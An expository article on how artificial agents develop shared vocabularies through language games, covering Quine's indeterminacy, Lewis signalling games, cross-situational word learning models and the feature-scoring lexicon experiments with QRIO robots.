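# How artificial agents settle what their words mean, and whether people can interpret the result

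## What a new word could mean, and the games agents play to settle it

An emergent language is a system of signals that artificial agents develop by interacting with one another rather than receive from a designer. The agents may be robots, simulated programs or neural networks. Since the mid-1990s, much of the research has relied on the language game, a scripted exchange in which a speaker uses words to direct a hearer to something, and both then learn whether the hearer got it right. Luc Steels, an AI researcher, borrowed the term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and turned the game into an experimental method. A population of agents starts without words, plays thousands of these games in pairs, and usually ends up with a vocabulary that works.

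In one example game, two robots face a large red ball, a small blue block and a green cone. The speaker says "tomiru", a word the hearer has never heard. The hearer guesses and points to the block. The speaker shakes its head and points to the ball. The hearer now knows which object the speaker meant, but not what "tomiru" means. It could mean red, large, round or, if the ball lies closest, near. It could also mean a combination, such as "large and red" or "round and near", so the four features allow fifteen possible meanings, counting single features and every combination. Pointing again would not help, because the gesture applies equally to the ball's colour, size, shape and position. As Wellens writes in *Coping with Combinatorial Uncertainty in Word Learning*, an agent "cannot point to meaning but only to objects". The hearer's remaining doubt about which aspect of a known object a word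 expresses is called referential uncertainty.

### Gavagai

The standard illustration comes from *Word and Object* (1960), in which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagines a linguist translating a wholly unknown language with no interpreter and no related language to help. Quine calls this radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in different situations and notes whether the speaker assents or dissents. Listening alone would not provide enough evidence. If the language has one sentence for "Animal" and another for "Rabbit", a speaker who sees a rabbit will volunteer only one of them, and the linguist has to try the other to learn that it also fits. The linguist must also guess which words mean yes and no. One way to check is to repeat the speaker's own remarks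 and see which reply comes back.

Quine argues that even if testing shows that the native speaker assents to "Gavagai?" exactly where an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?", the word might refer to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in the life of a rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit part and a rabbit stage, so the speaker would assent in the same situations under any of the three meanings. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but the question needs a native expression for "is the same as". A linguist who translates that expression as "belongs to the same animal as" can still translate "gavagai" as "rabbit part" and predict every answer.

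The example contains two problems, which the robotics literature tends to treat as one. *Flexible Word Meaning in Embodied Agents* (Wellens, Loetzsch and Steels, 2008) lists "undetached rabbit part" alongside food, a running animal and coming rain. Most of these are ordinary hypotheses that further observation could rule out. A teaching handout, *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, gives the example of a man who is already holding his bow and arrows, and so cannot be asking someone to hand them to him. Red, large, round and near are also hypotheses of this sort. Once the speaker uses "tomiru" for a small red block, "large" and "round" become less likely. Evidence shortens the list of hypotheses, though the list may be very long, and learning from an endless one is a separate mathematical subject.

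"Undetached rabbit part" applies in exactly the same situations as "rabbit", so no observed use of a word can show which of the two it means. Such candidates are indistinguishable meanings, and more games will not rule either of them out.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about what the words mean. The handout calls this indeterminacy and distinguishes it from underdetermination, where there is such a fact but too little evidence to find it. Quine's conclusion depends on a premise he states openly in *Indeterminacy of Translation Again* (1987), that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what observable behaviour reveals. Critics had objected that the thesis follows from his behaviourism and shows behaviourism to be absurd. Quine agreed that it follows but denied that it makes behaviourism absurd. He argued that linguistics has to be behaviourist because everyone learns a language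 by watching others speak and being corrected. The linguist's evidence is thin, but "the native speaker himself has had no other". A reader who thinks part of meaning is inside the head can accept everything Quine says about evidence and still reject his conclusion.

The remark about the native speaker also applies to robots, since a robot hearer has only utterances and their circumstances to go on. In practice, the linguist assumes that the native speaker resembles English speakers in having a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit parts. Children seem to favour some readings in a similar way. Loetzsch (2014), in *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, reviews a proposed "whole object bias", by which a child takes a new label to name the object and not its parts or its substance. Psychologists disagree about the source of such preferences. Some posit constraints specific to word learning,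 possibly innate, while others, most prominently Michael Tomasello, credit a general ability to understand what other people intend. The problem is simpler for artificial agents, because designers decide what an agent can perceive and so exclude most of Quine's rival meanings, such as rabbit parts. The experiments in this field therefore bear mainly on referential uncertainty.

### What an agent perceives and stores

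In each game, the topic is the object the speaker wants the hearer to identify, and the context is the set of objects present, including the topic.

A robot has to build categories such as "red" or "large" from its own measurements. Wellens and colleagues used two Sony QRIO humanoid robots, whose software tracked each object and measured it on ten channels, which are perceived dimensions such as width, brightness or position from left to right. The software scaled each channel from 0 to 1 and divided it into four regions, called features. An object with a value of 0.88 on the green–red channel, for example, has the feature "green-red-4". Each object has ten features, one per channel. If a word can stand for any combination of them, a hearer who knows which object is meant still faces 1,023 possible meanings. With sixty features, the number passes a billion billion, but if a word could express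 only one feature, there would be just sixty. The number of possible meanings therefore depends far more on how many features the designers let a word combine than on how many things the robot can measure.

An agent's lexicon is its own store of associations between words and meanings. Each association typically has a score, which Steels, in *The role of language in learning grounded representations*, describes as the agent's estimate of how well the association matches the group's usage. Grounding is the connection between a word and what an agent perceives or does. Steels calls an internal representation grounded when the agent can autonomously turn sensor data into that representation and the representation into movement. A word is grounded if the representation behind it is. Grounding is trivial for a pocket calculator, because pressing a key sets its internal state directly. It is much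 harder for a camera image of a ball, because nothing in the raw image separates the ball from its surroundings or identifies the properties that matter.

Two agents can ground a word in the same object and still give it different meanings. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2019) describes a game in which two robots look at one green toy monster. The speaker's camera records the colour as (7, 246, 9) and the hearer's as (5, 243, 2). Each agent stores its value under its own category and attaches the same new word, "fusemo", to that category.

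### One game, step by step

The script varies little from one robot experiment to another. In the version that Wellens and colleagues used, it runs as follows.

1. Two agents, drawn at random from the population, take over the two robot bodies, and chance decides which is the speaker. Both robots attend to the same objects and register each other's position and direction of view. Psychologists call this joint attention.
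2. The speaker picks one object at random as the topic.
3. The speaker searches its lexicon for words that fit the topic better than they fit the rest of the context. It then interprets its own utterance as a hearer would. If the result is a different object, it may invent a new word, a random string.
4. The hearer looks up the words in its own lexicon, compares the result with its own view of the scene and points to the best match. If it does not know the word, or if nothing matches, it shakes its head. (These robots never make the blind guess of the opening example.)
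5. The speaker compares the object the hearer chose with the topic, and nods if they are the same.
6. If they differ, or if the hearer has shaken its head, the speaker points to the topic.
7. Both agents adjust their lexicons in the light of the topic, the words and the outcome. A hearer that met a new word stores it with a first, weakly held meaning.

In later games the agents change partners and roles. Researchers usually judge the result by communicative success, the share of games in which the hearer identifies the topic. But the hearer can identify the topic even when the two agents give the word different meanings.

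Before the first word of such a game, the designers have already programmed the robots to pick objects out of a scene, take turns, point, nod and shake their heads. The robots also treat a nod as confirmation, which Quine's linguist had to work out by trial. Pointing settles which object is meant because the programmers have written a script that fixes what pointing is for. Loetzsch illustrates why this matters with a parent who points at a cow and says "cow". The parent might be trying to drive the cow away, or to get some milk. The child learns the word only if it knows that the parent is naming the thing in view.

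Cooperation is built in too. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes pairs of steerable cameras that played games about geometric figures on a white board. Speaker and hearer won or lost together, and the speaker had to register its topic with the monitoring program before it uttered anything, so it could not cheat. The experiment also gave the agents a stock of syllables and transmitted every word without error. A camera "pointed" by focusing on a spot, which the hearer's camera could then find. For the long runs with the QRIO robots, Wellens and colleagues recorded what the two robots perceived in 150 scenes and replayed the recordings to pairs of agents, which pointed by sending each other coordinates instead of gesturing.

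The agents start with no words, have not seen the objects before and, in many experiments, have no categories. No agent can ever inspect another agent's lexicon or chosen meaning, and no central controller makes their lexicons match.

Loetzsch accepts two criticisms of this design as a model of people. Humans rarely build a language from nothing, since children learn the one their parents speak. Children also don't need a partner who confirms or corrects every guess, and parents in some cultures give almost no such feedback. Paul Vogt and Hans Coumans compared this kind of game with "selfish" games that offer no feedback at all, and found that vocabularies still form but with much more difficulty. Loetzsch replies that the agents cannot work out what a partner intends, and that the pointing makes up for this. That seems fair for an experiment on mechanisms, but it also makes a robot's success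 weak evidence of how fast a child would learn without the same help.

### Names, features and conventions

How much uncertainty remains after the speaker points depends on what the designers let a word mean. In the Naming Game, which Steels introduced in 1995, words name individuals, as "Mary" does. In the usual version, both agents receive the scene as a list of uniquely identified objects, such as object-3 and object-8, with the same identifiers for both. The designers have therefore answered Quine's question in advance, and the hearer knows what a new word stands for as soon as the speaker points. Different agents still invent different names for the same object, and the population has to eliminate all but one. Steels gives two practical reasons for not using such names on the white board. The experimenter kept moving, adding and removing figures, so proper names would have multiplied,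 and recognising an object as the same one seen earlier is very hard for a machine.

In a guessing game about features the uncertainty returns. Loetzsch gives a context of three objects. One is heavy, medium-sized and square, another is light, small and round, and the last is heavy, tall and square. The speaker looks for a single feature that sets the topic apart. If the topic is the medium-sized object, only "medium" will do, because the tall object is heavy and square as well. A hearer that knows the speaker works this way can infer the meaning at once. If the topic is the small object, then "light", "small" and "round" all serve equally well, and the hearer has no ground for choosing. Context therefore helps by an amount that changes from scene to scene. (Names can mislead here. The colour naming game of Nevens and colleagues concerns a feature, not individuals, but its agents perceive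 nothing except colour, so a hearer has only to learn which range of colours a word covers.)

A hearer's wrong choice of meaning may go unnoticed for a long time. Steels describes a scene with a triangle at 0.35 on the horizontal channel and 0.40 on the vertical, and a rectangle at 0.70 and 0.85, both equally grey. If each channel is divided in half, the triangle is the only object on the left and the only one in the lower half. The speaker says "lu", meaning lower. A hearer that has stored "lu" as left points to the triangle, and the game succeeds every time this scene appears. This is a successful misunderstanding, in which the agents coordinate although they interpret the signal differently. Steels compares it to a colour-blind driver who stops because the uppermost traffic light is lit. When a new scene has more than one object on the left, the hearer can't tell which one "lu" refers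 to. It signals failure, the speaker points to the intended object, and the hearer adds "lower" as a rival meaning for "lu".

But if everything low on the board were also on the left, and vice versa, one agent could use a word to mean "lower" while the other took it to mean "left". They would always succeed and never discover the difference. More varied scenes would reveal it, whereas no scene could distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. The variety of scenes in an experiment therefore limits what its agents can learn about one another's words. Unlike Quine's linguist, an experimenter can inspect both lexicons and see a mismatch that the agents cannot.

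In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis approached meaning through coordination. In his signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver performs it. Lewis's example is a story from the American Revolution, in which the sexton of a Boston church hung lanterns to tell Paul Revere how the British were coming, one if by land and two if by sea. The reverse code would have worked as well, provided both men used it.

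With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, the sender has four possible plans and so does the receiver, which makes sixteen pairs. Two pairs succeed every time, two fail every time, and the other twelve succeed half the time. Lewis calls the two perfect pairs signalling systems. A signal gets its meaning when a population settles on one of them as a convention, a regularity that each member follows because the others do and would give up for another if the others switched. The sexton and Revere could agree on their code in English. Quine had objected that people could not agree on a first language this way, because they would have no language in which to do it. Lewis replied that precedent can sustain a convention without any agreement, so long as people expect one another to go on as before. The robots adjust scores after each game instead of reasoning about expectations,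 and their experiments test whether that is enough to establish a convention.

Many neural network experiments follow Lewis's design by using the referential game, a language game in which the hearer must identify the speaker's target, usually among alternatives. The design explains how a signal can become reliable, but it is less helpful in explaining what the signal expresses. Two lanterns could mean "they are coming by sea" or "ride out and warn of a landing". As long as that state and that act always go together, neither player has a reason within the game to prefer one reading to the other.

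## Ruling out meanings by comparing occasions of use

A hearer can reduce referential uncertainty by waiting for a new word to come up again. If "tomiru" means red, every object that speakers call "tomiru" will be red, but the objects' size, shape and position will vary. Working out a word's meaning from what its uses have in common is called cross-situational learning. Psychologists have proposed that children learn words partly this way, and researchers have built several versions of the method into artificial agents.

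### Elimination and counting

In the strict form of this method, the learner keeps only the meanings that were present every time a word was used. Suppose a learner considers four features (red, large, round and near), assumes that each word expresses just one of them, and hears "tomiru" in three scenes.

| Scene | Topic | Red | Large | Round | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large red ball, close by | yes | yes | yes | yes |
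| 2 | Small red block, close by | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | Large red box, far away | yes | yes | no | no |

After scene 1, all four features are candidates. Scene 2 rules out "large" and "round", and scene 3 rules out "near", which leaves "red". The box in scene 3 is large, but the learner has already excluded "large" and does not reconsider it.

In the counting form, the learner keeps a tally and picks the meaning that has occurred with the word most often. Here the tally is three for red, two each for large and near, and one for round, so both learners arrive at "red". Their results can differ when the hearer misperceives an object. Suppose the speaker next says "tomiru" about a small, distant red ball, and the hearer's camera registers it as brown in poor light. Of the four features, the hearer perceives only "round". The strict learner now has no candidates left. The counting learner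 has three for red and two for each of the others, so it still chooses "red".

*A computational study of cross-situational techniques for learning word-to-meaning mappings* (Siskind, 1996) turned the strict form into a working algorithm for a harder task. The simulated learner receives whole sentences, each with one or more guesses at what the speaker meant, and has to work out which part of the meaning belongs to which word. The meaning of "John lifted the ball" breaks into the fragments CAUSE, John, GO, ball and UP, and that of "Mary lifted the block" into CAUSE, Mary, GO, block and UP. Only CAUSE, GO and UP occur both times, so the meaning of "lifted" cannot include John, Mary, the ball or the block.

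This comparison shows which fragments a word's meaning may contain but not which it must contain. Siskind therefore adds the rule that every fragment of a sentence's meaning has to come from one of its words. If the learner already knows that "John", "the" and "ball" do not contribute CAUSE, then "lifted" must. For each word, the learner stores a set of possible fragments and a set of necessary ones. It removes fragments from the first set and adds fragments to the second until the two match.

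A single mistake can make an entry wrong. Suppose the learner hears "Mary lifted the ball" and wrongly guesses that it means Mary wants the ball. The only fragment this guess shares with the sentence about John is "ball", so the learner removes CAUSE, GO and UP from its entry for "lifted". A word with two senses, such as "left" in "Mary left school" and "Mary's left arm", causes the same problem. These errors then spread, because the learner uses each entry to interpret other words. Siskind therefore lets the learner add as few new senses as possible whenever a sentence fits nothing it has stored. The learner later deletes any sense that further sentences don't support. Children would need a similar tolerance for errors, because one report Siskind cites found that as many as 49% of the utterances they hear do not concern the here and now.

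Strict elimination is simple enough to allow exact calculation. Smith, Smith and colleagues, in *Cross-situational learning*, suppose that each use of a word presents its true meaning together with a fixed number of wrong ones, drawn at random from a larger stock. If the stock holds five wrong meanings and three appear at each use, two uses can never be enough, because at least one wrong meaning must appear both times. If the stock holds 50 and 25 appear each time, their formula gives about 13 uses for 99% certainty. If 49 of the 50 appear each time, it gives about 420. Learning is slower when the same wrong meaning appears more regularly beside the right one. The size of the stock does not slow learning in itself, and with five wrong meanings at each use, a larger stock makes the word easier to learn because any particular wrong meaning recurs less often.

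### An infinite list of candidates

Psychologists often credit Quine with the claim that a new word has infinitely many possible meanings on every occasion, and many have concluded that nobody could learn words without strong constraints that remove most of them. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, tested that conclusion mathematically. (They doubt that Quine made the claim, and read him as concerned with indistinguishable meanings.)

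Their ideal learner uses the strict form. Each time it hears the word, a set of meanings comes to mind, possibly an infinite set, and it discards every earlier candidate that is not among them. They make two assumptions:

1. The true meaning comes to mind every time.
2. Every wrong meaning has some chance of not coming to mind.

A wrong meaning could by chance remain a candidate through any number of exposures, so Blythe and colleagues define the learning time t* as the number of exposures after which the learner has identified the right meaning with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε. In a large population of learners, a fraction ε would still be undecided at t*.

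We number the wrong meanings 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write pₘ(t) for the probability that meaning m is still a candidate after t exposures, given that the learner has excluded all the meanings before it on the list. The probability L(t) that the learner has excluded every wrong meaning is the product of (1 − pₘ(t)) over all m. The learning time is finite for every ε exactly when the sum p₁(t) + p₂(t) + p₃(t) + … shrinks to zero as t grows. Assumption 2 guarantees this for a finite list but not for an infinite one, because infinitely many tiny probabilities can add up to a large number.

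In the simplest case, wrong meaning m comes to mind with a fixed probability aₘ at each exposure, whatever else comes to mind then or came to mind before. To survive t exposures it has to come to mind t times running, which has probability aₘᵗ, and so

L(t) = (1 − a₁ᵗ)(1 − a₂ᵗ)(1 − a₃ᵗ)…

Blythe and colleagues rank the wrong meanings by plausibility and let the probability that each one comes to mind follow a power law, aₘ = c·m^(−γ). Here m is the rank, c is the probability for the most plausible wrong meaning, and γ sets how quickly the probability falls with rank. In their main example c is 0.99 and γ is 0.01, so the probability falls very slowly. The top wrong meaning comes to mind 99% of the time, the hundredth about 95% and the millionth about 86%. The learner faces infinitely many wrong meanings at every exposure.

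The learner can still learn the word. The probability that a wrong meaning m survives t exposures is cᵗ·m^(−γt), so with each exposure this probability falls more steeply down the ranking. Once t exceeds 1/γ, which is 100 here, the sum of these probabilities over all wrong meanings becomes finite and then falls towards zero. Before that point, the learner has no chance of having ruled out every wrong meaning.

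By about exposure 460, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the most plausible wrong meaning. It has survived with a probability of just under 1%. The next on the list is only about 4% as likely to have survived, and the one after that less than 1% as likely. All the infinitely many candidates below the top one add only about a twentieth to the total risk. Leaving them out gives L(t) ≈ 1 − cᵗ, and setting this equal to 1 − ε gives

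t* ≈ ln(ε) / ln(c).

With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.99, this is −4.605 divided by −0.01005, or about 460 exposures. The shortcut works only when the answer is well above 1/γ. If c were 0.5 and γ still 0.01, the shortcut would give seven exposures, but the learner would need just over a hundred.

Blythe and colleagues checked the estimate by simulation, with lists of between two and 16.8 million wrong meanings. With the longest list, about 14 million wrong meanings came to mind at each exposure, yet for small values of ε learning took the same time as with the shortest list. Learning time also changed little when neighbouring meanings on the list tended to come to mind together.

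If the probabilities in a ranking fall off only logarithmically, they approach zero so slowly that the sum is infinite at every t, and a learner with an infinite list never finishes. In the paper's example of such a ranking, however, the problem would not appear until the list had at least 10¹⁸ entries.

Assumption 1 is unrealistic for children, who must often miss what a speaker has in mind. A strict learner that missed it even once would eliminate the true meaning. Blythe and colleagues also simulated a learner that counts how often each meaning has come to mind. It keeps its current candidate as long as that candidate is among the meanings that come to mind, and otherwise switches to whichever of those meanings has the highest count. In 10,000 runs with a hundred meanings, this learner could find the true one even if it came to mind on fewer than half of the exposures, though it took longer.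 The true meaning only had to come to mind more often than any single rival in the long run. This result comes from simulations with finite lists of meanings, since the proof for infinite lists covers only the strict learner.

The theorem refutes the argument that infinitely many candidate meanings make learning impossible. A learner's preferences, such as a bias towards whole objects, only have to favour the right meaning slightly, and need not single it out on any occasion. The proof assumes this slight preference, and it guarantees only that the learning time is finite, not that it is short.

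### Do plausible meanings remove the strange ones?

A meaning that can't be distinguished from the correct one violates assumption 2. If "undetached rabbit part" comes to mind whenever "rabbit" does, its probability is 1. One factor in the product is then 1 − 1ᵗ = 0, so L(t) stays zero however long the learner listens, which Blythe and colleagues accept.

They nevertheless suggest that strange meanings may do little harm to learning. They call a wrong meaning "shadowed" if it never comes to mind without a more plausible wrong meaning. A learner who has excluded the plausible meaning has also excluded the shadowed one, which therefore adds nothing to the learning time. They think Quine's strange meanings are excellent candidates for shadowing, since anyone who thinks of undetached rabbit parts will also think of rabbits.

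Comparing occasions of use can rule out "rabbit part" when "gavagai" means something other than "rabbit". Suppose it means "running", and the learner first hears it as a rabbit runs past. "Running", "rabbit" and "rabbit part" are all candidates. When the speaker later says "gavagai" of a running dog, the learner can exclude both "rabbit" and "rabbit part". But if "gavagai" means "rabbit", as in the case Quine described, every occasion that fits "rabbit" also fits "rabbit part", so the learner can't exclude either.

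If the learner sometimes forgot to consider "rabbit part", that would satisfy assumption 2, and the learner would drop that meaning and settle on "rabbit". But it would do so because of a lapse of attention, without any evidence of how the speaker uses the word, so it would settle on "rabbit" even if the speaker meant "rabbit part".

Blythe and colleagues have a better argument. Speakers themselves learned their words from others, and if learners could not infer a word's meaning, that meaning would be certain to change. Over time, words should come to have the kinds of meaning that learners find plausible. If the speaker and the learner rank meanings alike, "rabbit" is the right guess. The learner succeeds because of this shared ranking, as do robots whose designers gave them all the same features.

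A related difficulty affects ordinary meanings. Suppose "tomiru" means "red and near". Everything red and near is also red, so "red" is present on every occasion and strict elimination can never exclude it. Speakers withhold the word from distant red objects, but a learner that compares only the occasions on which they used it will not notice this. Blythe and colleagues acknowledge that learning words with specific meanings requires an extra bias. The learner could prefer the narrowest meaning that fits all the examples, or assume that different words have different meanings.

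### When the agents invent the words

All of this assumes that the word already has a settled meaning. In a population that starts without a language, two agents may use the same word for different things, so the occasions a hearer compares may have nothing in common. The strict form then leaves the hearer with no candidate meanings. De Beule, De Vylder and Belpaeme designed a method for this situation in *A cross-situational learning algorithm for damping homonymy in the guessing game*. Homonymy means that one word has several meanings.

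Their game gives the hearer less help than the robots had. The speaker does not point, and neither agent finds out whether the game succeeded, so the hearer has only a word and a set of objects in view. Each meaning in these simulations is an object, and the hearer has to work out which one the word names. De Beule and colleagues argue that choosing among several aspects of a known object is the same kind of problem.

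They object that plain counting wastes information. Suppose an agent hears a word with objects 1 and 2 in view, and later with objects 1 and 3. Counting gives object 1 half of the total and objects 2 and 3 a quarter each, although only object 1 was in view both times. In their method, the agent treats its scores for a word as probabilities and updates them as follows.

1. At the first hearing, it divides the probability equally among the objects in view, so objects 1 and 2 get 0.5 each.
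2. At the next hearing, every object that is not in view loses a fixed share of its probability. If the share is 30%, object 2 falls to 0.35.
3. The objects now in view have 0.65 between them. The agent divides most of this according to their previous scores and the rest equally. The more probability they held before, the larger the part that follows the previous scores. In this example that part is about 87%, and all of it goes to object 1, because object 3 had no score.

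The results are 0.61 for object 1, 0.35 for object 2 and 0.04 for object 3. Because old evidence fades and never permanently rules anything out, the agent can also follow a word whose meaning changes.

Agents need a separate rule for synonyms (several words for one object). Each word has its own score. When an agent hears a word, it raises that word's score and lowers the scores of any others it interprets the same way. When it speaks, it uses the highest-scoring word that it would itself interpret as the topic, and it invents a new word only if it knows none.

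In the simulation, 20 agents talked about 100 objects, with five in view in each game. The number of words in circulation peaked at 1,194 after about 10,000 games, because many agents had invented a word for an object before hearing anyone else's. The number then fell until there was one word for each object. De Beule and colleagues also measured how likely one agent's word for an object was to lead another agent to the same object without help from the context. This happened every time from about game 105,000, or roughly a thousand games per object.

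Earlier simulations by Andrew Smith and by Vogt and Coumans never reached one word per meaning. De Beule and colleagues attribute the improvement over Vogt and Coumans mainly to the rule against synonyms, so the simulation does not show how much the new way of updating meanings contributed. They do not prove that the method always converges.

Their agents also shared the same hundred possible meanings from the start. Smith, in *Semantic Generalisation and the Inference of Meaning*, dropped that condition. Each agent built its own categories by repeatedly dividing its channels in half, again without pointing or feedback. An agent's confidence in a meaning was the share of a word's recorded associations that belonged to that meaning. In one example, an agent invented the word "jch" for a narrow category covering an eighth of one channel. When its partner had the same category, the partner came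 to prefer that meaning for "jch". Its confidence was only 0.17, because it had associated the word with every meaning that could have picked out some object in the scene, but no other meaning scored higher. Comparing occasions can only select among categories that the learner already has, so when the partner lacked the category, it settled on one from a different channel, with a confidence of 0.11, and began to use "jch" for that. The inventor's confidence was then 0.47, compared with 0.69 when the two agreed.

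### Time, memory and the number of combinations

Even when a language is already settled, a child has limited time and an imperfect memory to learn it with. Smith and colleagues estimate that learning M equally common words takes about 2M·ln(M) uses when M is large. For 60,000 words, a common estimate of an adult's vocabulary, that is about 1.3 million uses. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (Holehouse and Blythe, 2018) reviews earlier calculations in which a strict learner could acquire this many words from 18 years of ordinary input, and often from much less. The exception was when a word's true meaning nearly always appeared with the same wrong meaning.

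Those calculations assumed perfect recall, so Holehouse and Blythe added forgetting. In their model, the strength of the association between a word and a meaning rises by one each time the learner hears the word and considers that meaning, and decays exponentially in between. The learner rules out a meaning only once its association is weaker than a rival's by a set amount. If associations last a few weeks, which Holehouse and Blythe consider realistic, the learner can still acquire 60,000 words from a moderate amount of speech. With an amount at the low end of published estimates, it must also assume that different words have different meanings. A learner could save memory by keeping a single guess and replacing it when it fails. Blythe and colleagues report that such strategies slow learning but do not change the conditions under which it is possible.

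A learner could acquire a vocabulary over 18 years without learning each word quickly. Wellens and colleagues object that children often seem to need only a few exposures to reach a usable meaning, while cross-situational learning takes far more. The figure of 460 exposures is for an unusually persistent wrong meaning, but it shows how large the gap can be.

Comparing still scenes cannot reveal the meaning of some words, because no single scene shows what they mean. "Open", for example, denotes a change from closed to open. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on pictures taken before and after an action, each pair with a sentence describing the action. The network learned to predict the words, and also to predict one picture from the other and the sentence. This extra task helped it more with verbs than with nouns, and most with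 verbs defined by their results, such as "open", "slice" and "fill".

A more general obstacle is the number of possible meanings when a word can mean any combination of features. Sixty features give 2⁶⁰ combinations, and an agent that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 36 years to check them all once. Wellens points out that such an agent can't score each candidate or hope to guess the right one. The theorem about infinite lists doesn't solve this problem, because its ideal learner keeps track of every candidate it hasn't ruled out, however many there are.

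The number of combinations matters less to a learner that does not list them. Spranger and Beuls (2016), in *Referential uncertainty and word learning in high-dimensional, continuous meaning spaces*, found that exponential growth in the number of dimensions had only a linear effect on the performance of machine learning algorithms. Siskind's two sets also avoid the list. With sixty features, each set has at most sixty entries, and together the sets define which combinations are still possible. But they are as fragile as strict elimination, and the learner has to know something about the other words in the sentence to establish that a feature is necessary.

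Counting tolerates errors, but its simple form needs a separate score for every combination of features. Wellens tested a population of 25 agents that kept such scores. In a small world of 32 objects and ten features, they eventually built a shared vocabulary, but only 20% of their games were succeeding by game 20,000. Agents that scored each feature of a word separately were succeeding in nearly 99% of games by that point. They also coped with a world of 8,124 objects and a hundred features, where the first kind failed. The two kinds of agent also differed in how they matched words to objects and when they changed their scores, so separate scoring may not account for the whole difference.

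## Adjusting a word's meaning feature by feature

An agent that cannot list every combination of features can keep one provisional meaning for each word and correct it slightly after every use. Wellens and colleagues built the lexicons of their QRIO robots this way. In their model, a word's meaning is a list of features, each with a certainty score between 0 and 1, so a word needs at most one score per feature, however many combinations are possible.

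The drawback of this saving is that separate scores cannot represent alternatives. An agent can be fairly sure of "red" and fairly sure of "near", but it cannot record that the word means one or the other and not both.

### Measuring how well a word fits

Speaking and listening both depend on a formula that compares a word with an object. Objects have scored features too. Let a be the sum of the word's scores for features that the object has, and a′ the sum of its other scores. Let b be the sum of the object's scores for features on the word's list, and b′ the sum of its others. Then

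similarity = (ab − a′b′) / ((a + a′)(b + b′)).

Suppose an agent's scores for "tomiru" are 0.6 for red, 0.3 for near and 0.1 for round. A block close by has four features, red, small, square and near, each with a score of 1. The word and the block share red and near, so a is 0.9, a′ is 0.1, and b and b′ are both 2. The similarity is (1.8 − 0.2) / 4, or 0.4. A large red ball close by shares three of its four features with the word, which gives 0.75. A distant green cone shares none, which gives −1, the lowest possible value.

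The formula simplifies to p + q − 1, where p is the share of the word's total score that fits the object, and q is the share of the object's total score that the word covers. The highest value, 1, means the two lists contain the same features, even if their scores differ.

A hearer combines the features of all the words it knows in an utterance. If two words share a feature, it keeps the higher score. It then points to the object most similar to the combined features, if the similarity is above zero.

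A speaker also has to consider the other objects, since "red" is little help when everything in view is red. For each word it knows, it takes the word's similarity to the topic and subtracts the word's similarity to the best-matching other object. If the ball is the topic and the block is beside it, "tomiru" scores 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35. In Loetzsch's published version of the program, the speaker then tries each remaining word together with those already chosen, and adds one only if the combination distinguishes the topic better. A word does not have to fit the topic completely, so agents often use words for objects that match only part of the meaning.

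### Inventing and correcting words

The remaining rules determine how words enter the lexicon and how their scores change.

1. **Inventing.** If the speaker checks its own utterance and arrives at an object other than the topic, it may invent a word. The probability equals the amount by which the wrong object fits the utterance better than the topic does. If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.3, the chance is 20%. A narrow miss rarely produces a new word, because the existing words may only need more time to develop. The new word receives every feature of the topic that the rest of the utterance has not expressed, all with very low scores.
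2. **Adopting.** A hearer that meets a new word first tries to manage with the words it knows. Once it has learned the topic, it gives the new word all the topic's features that those known words do not already express, again with very low scores.
3. **Raising and lowering.** After each game, both agents go through the words in the utterance. They slightly raise the score of each feature that the topic has and slightly lower the others. A feature whose score reaches zero drops off the list, which makes the word more general.
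4. **Adding after failure.** If the game failed, the hearer also adds the topic's unexpressed features to every word in the utterance, with very low scores. This makes the words more specific.

Suppose a hearer adopts "tomiru" when the speaker uses it for the small red block. The word's first meaning is red, small, square and near. If the speaker next uses it for a large red box far away, the scores for "red" and "square" rise while those for "small" and "near" fall. If the hearer pointed to the wrong object that time, it also adds "large" and "far" to the meaning. With further uses, the features that recur reach high scores and the rest disappear.

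A single misperception lowers a feature's score only slightly, whereas strict elimination would rule the feature out permanently. The model can also learn a word that means "red and near". Both features are present whenever speakers use the word, so both scores rise, and the agent needs no separate rule to prefer the narrower meaning. For the same reason, the agent will keep an irrelevant feature that always accompanies the relevant one.

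### What 25 agents built

Wellens and colleagues ran the model on the 150 recorded scenes, each with two to four objects from a set of ten. A population of 25 agents played 50,000 games, about 4,000 per agent, and the team repeated the experiment ten times. Each agent's lexicon reached its final size of 25 to 30 words within a few thousand games. Communicative success passed 80% around game 10,000 and reached 95% by the end. A hearer that pointed at random would succeed in a quarter to a half of its games.

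The agents' meanings converged much more slowly. Wellens and colleagues measured coherence by applying the similarity formula to different agents' meanings for the same word and averaging the results. At first the average was below zero, so the agents' lists differed more than they overlapped. Four agents' entries for "murifo" after 10,000 games show how much their meanings still differed.

| Feature of "murifo" | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
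|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Far | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Left | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Blue | – | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Height, second region | – | – | – | 0.10 |
| Height, third region | – | 0.10 | 0.25 | – |
| Height, fourth region | – | 0.19 | – | – |
| Features on the whole list | 5 | 12 | 7 | 11 |

All four agents associate the word with dark, far and left, and three of them also with blue. They disagree about height, and agent 2's list is more than twice as long as agent 1's. The formula gives agents 1 and 3 a similarity of about 0.37. Wellens and colleagues translate the emerging meaning as "far, left, uniformly dark and blue". Partial overlap is enough for many games, because the hearer only needs the topic to match better than one to three other objects.

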